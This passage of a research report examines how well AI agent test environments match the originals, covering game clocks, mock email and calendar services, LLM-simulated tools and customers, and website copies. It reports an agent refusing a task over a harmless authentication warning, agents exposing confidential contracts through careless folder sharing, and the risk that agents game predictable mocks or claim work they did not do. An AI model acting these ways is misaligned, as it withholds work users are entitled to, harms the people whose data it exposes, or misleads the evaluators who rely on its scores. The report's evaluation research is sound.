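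To measure the response time, the team had the Devbox display a marker that stood for one of the 18 actions and start a timer. The robot read the marker through the camera and moved the joystick, and the timer stopped when the right electrical signal arrived. Over 30 trials for each movement, the average was usually about 165 milliseconds, though a few movements took under 130. At 60 frames a second,

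0.165 × 60 ≈ 9.9

so the game advances about ten frames before the joystick responds. That is similar to a person's reaction time and roughly 30 times the average delay from sticky actions. It excludes the time a neural network needs to choose the action.

Agents could still learn under these conditions. Javed and colleagues trained them from scratch on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo for five and a half hours at a time, with at least four runs per game, and scores rose in all six. They did not train the same agent in an ordinary ALE, which waits for the agent to act, so these results don't show how much the delay lowered scores.

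Their second experiment is more informative about fidelity. They let agents learn for six hours, then tested each saved policy on its original robot and on another robot and joystick of identical design. The policies did worse on the other robot in all six games, and the losses were largest where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the team let the agents keep learning on the new robot in Pong and Kangaroo, performance improved again.

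The game code was the same on both robots, so slight mechanical differences must have lowered the scores. A policy from a turn-based emulator would have much more to adjust to. Javed and colleagues expect larger losses there, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Training with the delay included

An alternative is to add the delay to the emulator and train there. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot* describes a project that did this for Pong. It trained in the Stella emulator, then used a Stretch 3 robot to push an arcade stick.

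The usual way to simulate delay is a queue that holds every action for a fixed number of frames. The project rejected it because a queue lets sudden reversals through. If the policy alternates between up and down every frame, the game receives the same alternation, only later. A frame lasted 33 milliseconds, but the robot needed about 300 to move the stick. The simulator therefore turned each change of direction into a short sequence in which the old direction continued for a few frames, the stick passed through neutral, and the new direction began. It drew the timing at random from a distribution fitted to about 1,100 measurements on the robot.

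| Delay during training | Training steps | Final reward in the emulator (maximum 21) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3 million | about 20 |
| Constant, 15 to 20 steps | about 50 million | about 18 |
| Random, based on measurements | about 500 million | about 14 |

The agents trained with a constant delay did poorly on the robot. The one trained with random delays won, mostly by finding a position from which it hardly had to move the paddle. This is a legitimate way to win, but it avoids the timing problem more than it solves it. The project covers one game and reports no average score on the robot, so it is evidence that this kind of transfer is possible, but with more than 150 times as much training.

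### VideoGameBench and its paused version

Language models usually take seconds to respond. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models that accept images on ten games: seven well-known Game Boy and DOS titles and three secret ones. The emulator kept running while a model worked out its reply, so the game had often changed by the time the reply arrived. The team therefore added VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses the emulator until the model acts.

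Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best score on the full benchmark, completing 0.48 percent of it, and tied for the best on Lite with 1.6 percent. The difference comes entirely from the number of games, not from pausing. In both versions, Gemini reached the first checkpoint of Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8 percent of that game, and scored zero in every other game. The full benchmark averages these scores over ten games, while Lite averages them over three.

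Averaging only the three games that both versions include gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Running clock | Paused clock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Pausing helped two of the five models reach one more checkpoint, and each model played each game only once. Zhang and colleagues write that every model did considerably better on Lite, perhaps because they saw better play between checkpoints, but the scores don't support the claim. The models were so weak at the games that pausing could make little difference to their scores.

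### Paired results from late 2026

Newer models play well enough for the clock to matter a great deal. Four studies from October and November 2026 each ran their tasks both with the clock running and with it stopped. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 web tasks and games, such as winning an auction before it closes. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used 100 minigames, including one in which the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Pan and colleagues used six types of game, described to the models in text. For *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 120 browser games and added the 34 games of an existing benchmark, GameWorld.

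| Tasks | Agent | Clock stopped | Clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 web tasks and games | Claude Opus 5, high reasoning effort | 70% | 14% |
| 50 web tasks and games | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 70% | 24% |
| 100 minigames | GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning effort tested | 75% | 9% |
| Six game types, score out of 100 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| Six game types, score out of 100 | Jev | 28.3 | 13.5 |
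| 34 GameWorld games | GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| 34 GameWorld games | GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

In Pan and colleagues' two rows, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six game types when the games waited, but lost clearly on average when they didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol takes about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, a decision model that scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing text, takes about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol's live score in Snake works out at one piece of food in ten games. Anyone who used the paused test to choose between the two for live play would have picked the wrong model.

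Pausing the environment can also change which model settings score best. More reasoning improved the paused scores of all six models that Tang and colleagues compared. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 42 to 58 percent. With the clock running, the same change lowered its score from 16 to 8 percent, while other models gained slightly. The best setting on a paused clock therefore does not reliably predict the best setting on a live one.

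Pausing the environment can also hide differences between harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and turns its replies into actions. VISTA carries out at most one action per reply, and GPT-6.1 Sol's replies took about six seconds. AutoPILOT lets the model write a short program that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds until it returns control to the model. On the GameWorld games, the two harnesses scored almost the same with the games paused and 37 points apart with them running. The difference was largest in games that punish an idle player. In the 40 browser games of this kind, VISTA's success rate fell from 56.7 percent paused to 16.7 percent live, and AutoPILOT's fell from 73.3 to 62.5 percent. Agents could restart after a loss, so these figures include wins on later attempts.

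VISTA had earlier helped an off-the-shelf model get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that wait for each move. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent on that test and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. Evidently, a model can score almost perfectly on games that wait and still lose most of the games that don't.

Slowing the game clock helps show why agents fail. Aggarwal and Welleck ran GPT-6 Astra on the same minigames at several speeds. It solved 9 percent at normal speed, 17 percent at a quarter of normal speed, 48 percent at a sixteenth and 57 percent at a sixty-fourth. They note that agents often need more than ten seconds per action. At a sixty-fourth of normal speed, ten seconds is only about 0.16 seconds of game time, close to a human reaction time. A person who tried 20 of the minigames at normal speed solved nine, or 45 percent.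 Astra therefore looks at least as capable as this player when its delays are roughly human, though it does far worse at normal speed. A comparison with one person on 20 tasks is weak evidence, but it suggests that slowness accounts for most of the model's failures.

When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to run code, it compensated for its slowness by writing scripts that located the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Its live score rose from 9 to 31 percent. Whether the higher score counts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that wants the task done should allow code, since it would do so in practice, but a researcher should not allow it when measuring how fast the model itself perceives and reacts.

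### Live clocks are also settings

A test environment that keeps running while the agent thinks can still differ from the original in timing. Pan and colleagues ran Temple, an obstacle-dodging game, at between 30 and 70 percent of its original speed and called this the live condition. Tang and colleagues gave their agents one picture a second, so even an infinitely fast model could not have seen an enemy change direction between pictures.

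Designers also choose the deadlines. Tang and colleagues asked 27 people to try their tasks at normal speed. People succeeded in 72 percent of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7 percent for the best agent. On the web tasks, people succeeded in only 7.3 percent of attempts, compared with 52.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, probably because people needed longer to read unfamiliar instructions. But the designers meant the tasks to be feasible for humans, and real shops and cinemas would not stay in business if fewer than one customer in ten could complete a purchase, so the web deadlines are probably stricter than those of the originals.

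Live scores also depend on the computers that run the model. The same model can do better next month because its provider has bought faster chips. To remove this influence, Tang and colleagues added a token clock, which charges the agent for the text it generates, including its reasoning. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model generates n tokens before acting, the game advances by

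Δt = n / 64 seconds

whatever the real delay was. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent under this rule at high reasoning effort, between its live 14 and its paused 70.

The token clock makes results easier to repeat, but it has its own fidelity gap. In one live game of Gomoku, which allowed ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds and ran out of time. The token clock would have counted the same move as 23.5 seconds. A fast model therefore loses a speed advantage that its users would have in practice.

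### NetHack and the full moon

NetHack is a dungeon game that waits for the player's every move, so a slow agent loses nothing by thinking, but the computer's calendar keeps advancing between moves. In 2024, Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk were training a neural network to play NetHack when a model that usually scored about 5,000 points suddenly dropped to about 3,000.

They looked for a fault in their software by going back to older code, restoring a backup of the whole software stack and rolling back the graphics processor libraries, but the score stayed at about 3,000. After hours of this, Cupiał asked the model's author, Jens Tuyls, who answered, "Oh yes, it's probably a full moon today," according to the news report *what kind of bug would make machine learning suddenly 40 worse* (2024).

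NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock. At full moon it shows the player a message, adds one point to a hidden value called Luck, and mostly keeps werecreatures in their animal form. These changes make the game slightly easier for a person, but the network had not trained with them and played worse. No one seems to have traced the exact cause, though the message or the altered events may have led the network into situations it had never learned to handle.

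Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the date the game reads, just as they fix the random seed. Cupiał and Wołczyk's system for making their runs repeatable did not control the computer's clock. NetHack divides the lunar month into eight phases, so a test on a random day has roughly a one in eight chance of running under the full-moon rules.

The copy was entirely faithful here, because human players face the same rules on the same nights. Fixing the date makes scores comparable but removes rule changes that are part of the original game. An evaluator who wants to know how well an agent plays NetHack under the conditions people face should test on several dates and report which ones.

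### When to stop the clock

*GameWorld* (2026) gives the main argument for pausing. In a live game, a slow model faces a harder position by the time it acts, so its score reflects both the quality of its decisions and the speed of its replies. If the game pauses while the model thinks, every model faces the same game. This is a good reason to pause when the aim is to measure planning or to compare the decisions of models running on different servers. If the original environment also waits for the agent, as NetHack does, pausing creates no fidelity gap. Most coding tasks are similar, apart from an overall time limit.

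Pausing the environment is misleading when the evaluator makes claims about real-time play. An agent that completes a paused platform game has shown that it can choose the right jumps, but not that it can make them in time. Comparisons with people need particular care because the usual human scores in Atari papers come from people who played at full speed, while the agents' games paused between decisions.

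The most useful evaluations report both paused and live scores, because together they separate slow agents from weak ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 75 percent of the hardest minigames when the game paused for its replies and 9 percent live, so faster replies would help it a lot. The smaller GPT-6 Luna, averaged over all difficulty levels, solved 29.8 percent paused and 6 percent live, so it would still fail most of the tasks with unlimited time. Live results should also include the distribution of response times, since an average can hide the delays that lose games. In Pan and colleagues' Mario tests, the language model MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed usually replied in under a second, but one request in twenty took more than 13 seconds.

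## Mock services and simulated tool responses

Email, calendar and chat services mostly do little until the agent acts, so pausing the clock changes little. Their copies differ from the originals in what they return when the agent reads a message or moves a meeting. Some evaluators write a program that imitates the service, some run comparable real software, and others have a language model generate each response. Many tests also need a customer for the agent to talk to, usually played by a language model.

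### How a mock service works

A program uses an online service through its API. It sends a request to an endpoint, an address for one operation such as listing messages, and gets back named fields with values. Li and colleagues built mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack for ClawsBench. Each mock offers the original's endpoints but runs as a separate program with its own database.

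In one ClawsBench task, the agent has to rebalance an on-call rota:

1. The evaluator fills the databases with the documents, events and messages that matter, adds unrelated ones as clutter, and saves a snapshot.
2. The agent reads the rota in Docs, checks Calendar for people on leave, and reads requests to swap shifts in Slack. It does this with typed commands and scripts, not through web pages.
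3. The agent posts the new rota to Slack, and the mock adds the message to its database.
4. A grading program compares the databases with the snapshot and gives a score. The evaluator can then restore the snapshot for the next run.

An agent that only claims to have posted the rota gets no credit, because the grader checks the database, not the agent's account of its work. None of the six models that Li and colleagues tested ever solved this task.

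### Recording the original

The mocks are only useful if they respond as Google and Slack would. Karten and colleagues' step-by-step comparison doesn't work on a live service, so Li and colleagues compared the mocks with recordings instead. They sent requests from real accounts, saved each request with its response, and sent the same requests to the mocks. They compared the field names and value types at every level, the form of empty lists, and the changes each request caused. Automated conformance tests repeat these comparisons whenever someone edits a mock. The team also kept a log of "quirks", its term for surprising behaviour in the real services.

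| Service | Endpoints in the mock, out of those in the real API | Recorded pairs | Conformance tests | Quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

The comparisons exposed 11 recurring classes of bug, which Li and colleagues fixed before testing any agents. From most to least frequent, they were:

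1. After a change, the mock returns the whole object, while the real service returns only a few fields.
2. The mock returns a field with the value null (meaning "no value"), while the real service omits the field.
3. The mock ignores the requested output format, which in the real service determines the fields.
4. An empty list has the wrong form.
5. The mock includes fields that still have their default values, while the real service leaves them out.
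6. A list gives every detail of each item instead of a summary.
7. All items of one type have the same fields, although in Gmail, for example, built-in labels and user-made labels differ.
8. Something that always exists in the real service is missing.
9. The mock flattens nested data or loses its inner fields.
10. A change has the wrong side effects.
11. A value that the real service calculates afresh never changes.

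Several of these bugs, including the most frequent one, give the agent more information than the original would, which can make a mock slightly easier than the real service. For example, if the mock returns every detail of an event after the agent edits it, the agent can skip a request that it would need in the real calendar.

### Two bugs from the agent's side

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's meetings in order of time, and the agent writes a short script. In Google Calendar, the start of a timed event has only a dateTime field, and the start of an all-day event has only a date field. A mock with the null bug returns both fields for every event, with the unused one set to null. A script that checks whether dateTime exists would work on the real calendar. On the mock, an all-day event such as a public holiday passes the check, and the script crashes when it tries to read a time from null.

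A careless script, by contrast, reads dateTime from every event without checking that the field exists, and drops any event where the value is null. This works on the mock, but on the real calendar the missing field stops the script at the first all-day event. The mock's bug can therefore lower the score of an agent that would succeed on the real calendar and raise the score of one that would fail.

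Wrong side effects can do more damage because they alter what the agent does next. When a user sends a draft in Gmail, the draft disappears and the message moves to sent mail. Suppose a mock sends the message but keeps the draft. An agent that checks its work finds the draft, concludes that sending failed, and sends it again. The database then holds two copies of the message, and the grader may mark the agent down for a mistake it wouldn't have made in Gmail. Training on such a mock could also teach an agent to delete every draft after sending it, which in Gmail would only produce an error.

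### What the recordings miss

The tests cover only what someone recorded. The Gmail mock has 62 endpoints but 33 recorded pairs, so if each pair belongs to one endpoint, at least 29 endpoints have no recording. By the same count, at least seven Calendar endpoints have none. A recorded endpoint also accepts many combinations of options, and each recording covers only one.

A response can have the right structure but the wrong content. A search for old messages with attachments could return the wrong messages in the correct format, and comparing field names and types would not reveal this. Missing endpoints are a simpler problem. An agent that tries one of the 38 Slack operations absent from the mock gets an error where a real workspace would have responded.

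Li and colleagues also left two known differences in place. The mock calendar always includes two fields that Google sometimes omits, but this does not affect any grader. Comments on documents are at an address under Docs, whereas Google serves them through Drive.

The conformance tests are good evidence that the mocks resemble the originals in structure. They don't show whether that resemblance affects scores, and Li and colleagues say they cannot confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different results. They could test this with fairly little effort by putting the 11 classes of bug back and running the same agents again.

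### Is a matching interface enough?

*ClawEnvKit*, whose benchmark of 1,040 tasks cost about $80 in model fees to generate, makes the most explicit case for relying on mocks. It argues that an agent working with an online service has to choose a tool, fill in the parameters, recover from errors and coordinate several steps, and that these skills depend on the service's interface, not on the software behind it. The mocks have the same endpoints, parameters and response structures as the real services, so by this reasoning an agent that sends a valid email request to the mock has shown the ability it would need for Gmail.

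The argument is reasonable if the interfaces match, which is doubtful. When ClawEnvKit needs a new service, it prompts a language model for a *simplified* server with four to seven endpoints. The example request for its Gmail mock goes to /gmail/send, and a sample log shows the agent filling in the recipient as a separate field. Google's own API uses a longer address and expects the whole message in one encoded block. The Gmail mock in ClawsBench has 62 endpoints and still lacks five of those in the real API.

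Interface details also have a large effect on results. In ClawsBench, each of the six models completed at most 8 percent of tasks in the OpenClaw agent software when it had no instructions for the services. With instructions and a set of general working rules, the models completed between 39 and 63 percent. Agents without the instructions made over a thousand errors by inventing commands.

*ClawEnvKit* supports its argument with an inspection of 52 runs in which the agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4. In 43 of them, the mock rejected a request because the agent used a wrong parameter name. Five failed because the agent did not retry after a deliberately injected error, and four had other causes. The grader had not penalised a valid alternative solution in any of the runs. This is useful evidence about the grader, but the inspection did not compare the mocks with any real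 service. Differences between the two could even have caused some of the 43 rejections. Although the agents should have followed the tool descriptions they were given, a model that used parameter names it remembered from the real Gmail would fail in the mock and succeed in the original. The inspection doesn't separate such cases from ordinary carelessness.

The other supporting evidence is a claim that each model's scores on the full benchmark and on a 104-task version are within 2 percent of each other, but the published scores contradict it. MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full set and 51.4 on the smaller one, while MiniMax M2.7 scored 49.4 and 44.9, which reverses their ranking. Closer agreement would have shown little about fidelity, since both sets run on the same mocks and would share any gap between those mocks and the real services.

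### Schema changes, authentication, rate limits and permissions

*ClawEnvKit* acknowledges that real services change their data formats and require authentication, but says neither affects the core skills it measures. But it also warns, in its list of limitations, that an agent could score well by exploiting the predictability of the mocks and then fail on real services.

Format changes in the original service affect comparisons between models least, because every model faces the same old format. They matter more for claims about the current service. Li and colleagues made or refreshed their recordings between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of their agent runs, and can repeat the recording process with one command. Re-recording can reveal changes in the original, a check that isn't available for a mock built without recordings.

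The ClawsBench mocks display a warning that authentication is disabled, which no Gmail user would see. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused to continue because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks. In Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, the same model saw the warning and carried on. Refusals lower the rate of completed tasks but also prevent harmful actions, so the warning made GPT-5.4 look both less capable and safer in OpenClaw. Its rate of unsafe actions there was 7 percent, the lowest of the six models, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the refusals.

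Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given time, are absent from ClawsBench. ClawEnvKit imitates them with random errors, and the details make these much milder than the real thing. The mocks disrupt 25 percent of requests, and 70 percent of the disruptions are errors, so any one request fails with probability

0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175

Each draw is independent, so an agent that retries immediately succeeds 82.5 percent of the time, as often as one that waits. Under a real limit, retries fail until the allowance renews. Every model and agent program scored 100 for recovering from errors in ClawEnvKit's benchmark, so this part of the test didn't distinguish between them.

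Permissions are the part of a mock that matters most for safety. In Google Drive, sharing a folder also shares the files inside it. ClawsBench reproduces this inheritance, but according to Li and colleagues, earlier mocks such as AppWorld and WorkBench do not. Some agents in ClawsBench shared whole folders without looking at their contents. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, running in Google's agent software, exposed confidential contracts with a single request in all ten runs where it had instructions on the services. Without inherited permissions, sharing the folder would have exposed nothing, and the grader would have recorded a safe run.

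ClawEnvKit's argument therefore best supports the narrow claim that an agent can use a documented interface, and is much weaker support for predictions about what the agent would do with someone's real account.

### Real applications as stand-ins

In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to simple mocks, arguing that a task's difficulty depends on its data as well as its instructions. The same request to find a document is easier to complete when the folder holds one file than when it holds ten. In their view, small invented databases drastically reduce realism.

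The Toolathlon benchmark has 108 tasks in 32 real applications with 604 tools. Two thirds of the tasks start from prepared data, such as a university course with dozens of students. Where possible, the agent works with the live service, such as Google Sheets, Notion or the Snowflake database. Some graders fetch current facts, such as Nvidia's latest shareholders, because a stored answer would go out of date.

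Testing agents on live Gmail is impractical because a realistic inbox contains messages from hundreds of senders. Every evaluator would have to register hundreds of accounts and reset the inbox before each run. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced Gmail with Poste.io, an open-source mail server that they run themselves, and the shop platform Shopify with WooCommerce. They also host their own copies of Canvas, which is course software, and Kubernetes, which manages groups of computers. These two copies run the same programs as the originals, so the remaining gaps lie mainly in the data and configuration.

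Poste.io is real software, but it stands in for Gmail in the test. An ordinary mail server sorts messages into folders, while Gmail uses labels and allows several on one message, so a task about labels makes sense in ClawsBench's imitation of Gmail but not in Poste.io. Toolathlon's agents reach most applications through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to software. Many existing connectors had bugs or lacked necessary tools, so the team repaired them or wrote its own, but an agent's owner may be using the unrepaired versions.

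The best model in Toolathlon's original 2025 evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6 percent of the tasks. Realistic data may not be what made them hard, since the tasks also have deliberately vague instructions and took that model about 20 tool calls each. A direct test would run the same tasks with the full data and with a simplified version. Until someone does this, the argument for using real applications is plausible but untested, much like the argument for careful mocks.

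### Responses written by a language model

Developers have to program a separate mock for each service. A language model can imitate almost any service from its documentation, which makes it attractive for tests with hundreds of tools.

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), used this method to look for dangerous behaviour. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 144 test cases and was also used separately to judge whether the agent had caused harm. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures would be valid in the real world. That is accurate enough to produce a list of incidents for people to inspect, but not to estimate how often an agent causes harm, because nearly a third of the reported failures were false alarms. Checking the reported failures also cannot uncover dangers that a real tool would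 have caused and the imitation did not.

The ToolBench benchmark relied on more than 16,000 online APIs. Some stopped working or changed, so the same agent could score differently from one month to the next. To reduce this variation, StableToolBench (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) first looks for a saved response to the same request. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, a language model writes a response based on the API's documentation and earlier examples. This makes scores easier to repeat, but the model-written responses are least reliable for APIs with few saved examples, which need them most.

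Keeping track of changes is harder for a simulator than writing one plausible response. If an agent cancels an order, every later response must treat the order as cancelled. Wang, Todd and colleagues tested this ability in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) by asking GPT-4 to predict the next state of simple text games. When an action changed the state in a non-trivial way, the model was right at most 59.9 percent of the time. If errors were independent, it would get five such changes in a row right only about 8 percent of the time. Current models probably do much better, but under the same assumption, even a simulator that is right on 99 percent of calls would get through 20 calls without an error only 82 percent of the time.

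Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to commercial customer support in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, simulating 281 tools from the production catalogue of Dialpad, a business communications company. They ruled out live tools because of rate limits, the risk of changing real customers' data, and the frequent lack of a separate test environment. For each call, a language model receives the tool's specification, the agent's arguments, the state of the fictional customer's account and the conversation so far. It checks the arguments and returns either structured data or a recoverable error. The system can also simulate failures on request and stores earlier responses.

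The tasks are based more closely on real data than the responses are. The team extracted workflows from about 350,000 real support transcripts and turned them into 80 sets of instructions, which experts checked. From 1,800 candidate scenarios, they kept 500 highly rated ones for which GPT-5.5 had produced a successful conversation. This probably removed scenarios that made no sense, but it may also have removed awkward ones that real customers bring.

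GPT-5.4 came first among 17 models, with an average pass rate of 45 percent. Five language models judged every conversation, and its pass rate ranged from 33.8 to 58.6 percent depending on the judge. The main results concern the agents and the judges, not the mocked tools, which Laskar and colleagues acknowledge remain simulations. An error in a simulated response could therefore affect every judge's verdict without being noticed. If an agent invented an order number, for example, the real system would find no such order, but a language model simulating the tool might return a convincing one and let the agent continue. The company has records of real tool calls, so it could hide some of the responses, ask the model to reproduce them and count the mistakes, much as the conformance tests do for ClawsBench.

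### Simulated users

In the 2024 benchmark tau-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as to return two items and exchange a third. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result. The simulated customer is part of the environment, and it can differ from real customers just as a mock inbox can differ from Gmail.

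*UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, even though the task was meant to test whether the agent would collect that information. The most common failure the benchmark found in simulated users barely shows in the agent's score, so a good result can conceal it. *UserProxyBench* checks whether simulated customers follow their instructions, which is a lower standard than behaving like people.

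Studies comparing simulated users with real people began to accumulate in 2025. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that compared simulated shoppers with records of real online shopping sessions and found that the simulated shoppers took substantially different steps. Two larger studies in 2026 measured how such differences affect an agent's score.

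Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tau-bench tasks, then had 31 language models play the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8 percent, a difference of 14 points.

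The simulated customers wrote quite differently from people. For GPT-4o, the shares of messages with each feature were:

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues express each difference as a similarity score. If M is the model's rate and H the human rate, then:

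similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means the rates are equal. GPT-4o scores 6.7 for short messages and 47.6 for politeness. The formula compares overall rates, so a simulator that made every customer moderately polite could match a mix of very polite and rude people while still lacking the customers who are hardest to serve.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simulators create an easy mode, because they volunteer complete information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely get angry. This is a sensible explanation, but their follow-up complicates it by showing that more human-sounding text does not guarantee a more accurate score. They rewrote the instructions for one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to make it act more like the people in the study, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to the human rates, but the overall similarity index fell from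 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in agent success between simulated and real users grew. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users gave the agent *lower* success rates than people did, apparently because they followed their instructions poorly.

The measure of the gap in agent success, called expected calibration error, sorts tasks by difficulty into groups and averages the differences:

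ECE = Σ (share of tasks in group) × |success with simulator − success with people|

GPT-4o had an error of 0.096, or almost 10 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people with one another, the error was 0.081. By this measure, GPT-4o was nearly as close to people as people were to each other, even though it wrote so differently. Other models had larger errors, including GPT-5.1 at 0.172.

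Seshadri and colleagues used only the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first varied the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate over all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent was the same throughout, but a nine-point gap between two published agents would look like a real difference in ability.

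Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a set of 18 tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, at which the agent had succeeded in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of five runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated average on this set is 50 percent by construction. With the American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations, about five points lower. Comparing that result with the figure of 67 percent or more would exaggerate the gap, because the 18 tasks are not typical of the 115.

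That average is small because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0 percent of the time. Seshadri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that simulated users underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderate ones. Some of the pattern may be chance. A task with a true success rate of 30.8 percent still produces five failures in a row about 16 percent of the time, so some tasks probably looked impossible only by chance. Running the simulator again on the same tasks would show how much of the difference remains.

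Differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, because everyone faced the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was wider among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1 and 33.4 percent. Differences between the countries were small and not significant. A single simulated customer produces one score, which cannot represent both groups of Americans.

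In both studies, people talked to only one agent. The results therefore show how much a score can change, but not whether the ranking of two agents would change. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

The human results also have a fidelity gap, because the participants were playing a part. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The customer was mainly responsible for 62.2 percent of the failures with people, compared with 40.0 percent of those with simulated users. Some of the participants' mistakes reflect ordinary confusion that a real agent must handle. Others may have come from misreading invented instructions, which a real customer would not need.

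The same caution applies to the participants' opinions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that tau-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. The check was probably too strict in some of these cases, since it accepts only one final database state. But participants see only the conversation, so they may be satisfied even when the agent has refunded the wrong item.

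## Copies of websites and desktop computers

Many agents use a browser as a person would, by looking at pages, clicking and typing, so their test sites must look right as well as respond correctly to requests. Developers copy only part of a commercial site because the whole is too large to reproduce. They often leave out logins, pop-ups and bot checks, which can stop an agent on the real web.

### Four ways to copy a site

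The simplest copy of a website is a set of saved pages. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 sites, stores the pages that people visited while doing each task. The text, pictures and layout are authentic, but Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the copy covers only the recorded route. If the person found a hotel by clicking on a map and the agent tries the search box instead, there may be no saved page to show it. Evaluators therefore compare each of the agent's actions with the recorded one, which can penalise an equally good route.

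WebArena runs working open-source software on the evaluator's own computers. Its 812 tasks use a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and a GitLab site for sharing code. The GitLab site runs the real GitLab software, but the forum, which stands in for Reddit, runs on different software from Reddit's. Search, forms and databases all work, so the agent can complete a task by any route the software allows.

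The third method is to build a replica of a named site, as Garg and colleagues did for the eleven sites in REAL. Each replica keeps its data in the agent's own browser, so no other customer can take the last table at a restaurant while the agent is still choosing. The evaluator can add delays and errors, and can hide the screen-reader labels that many agents rely on.

Coding agents now build replicas in much larger numbers. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, in which a coding agent receives screenshots of a site and writes the pages, server program and database. VeriEnv produced 149 sites and 7,400 tasks. *WebHarbor* (2026) presents 153 sites that coding agents built and volunteers checked. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates a small site for each task, then adds pop-ups and delays.

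| Kind of copy | Example | What it keeps | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved pages | Mind2Web | Real text, pictures and layout | Everything off the recorded route; pop-ups and CAPTCHAs |
| Self-hosted software | WebArena | Working search, forms and databases | Pop-ups, cookie notices, network delay and bot checks; the login step, in the usual set-up |
| Hand-built replica | REAL | The main pages and functions of a named site; optional delays and errors | Logins, CAPTCHAs, changing prices and stock |
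| Site built by a coding agent | WebForge | Real product data; added pop-ups, cookie notices and delays | A server, other users and live data |

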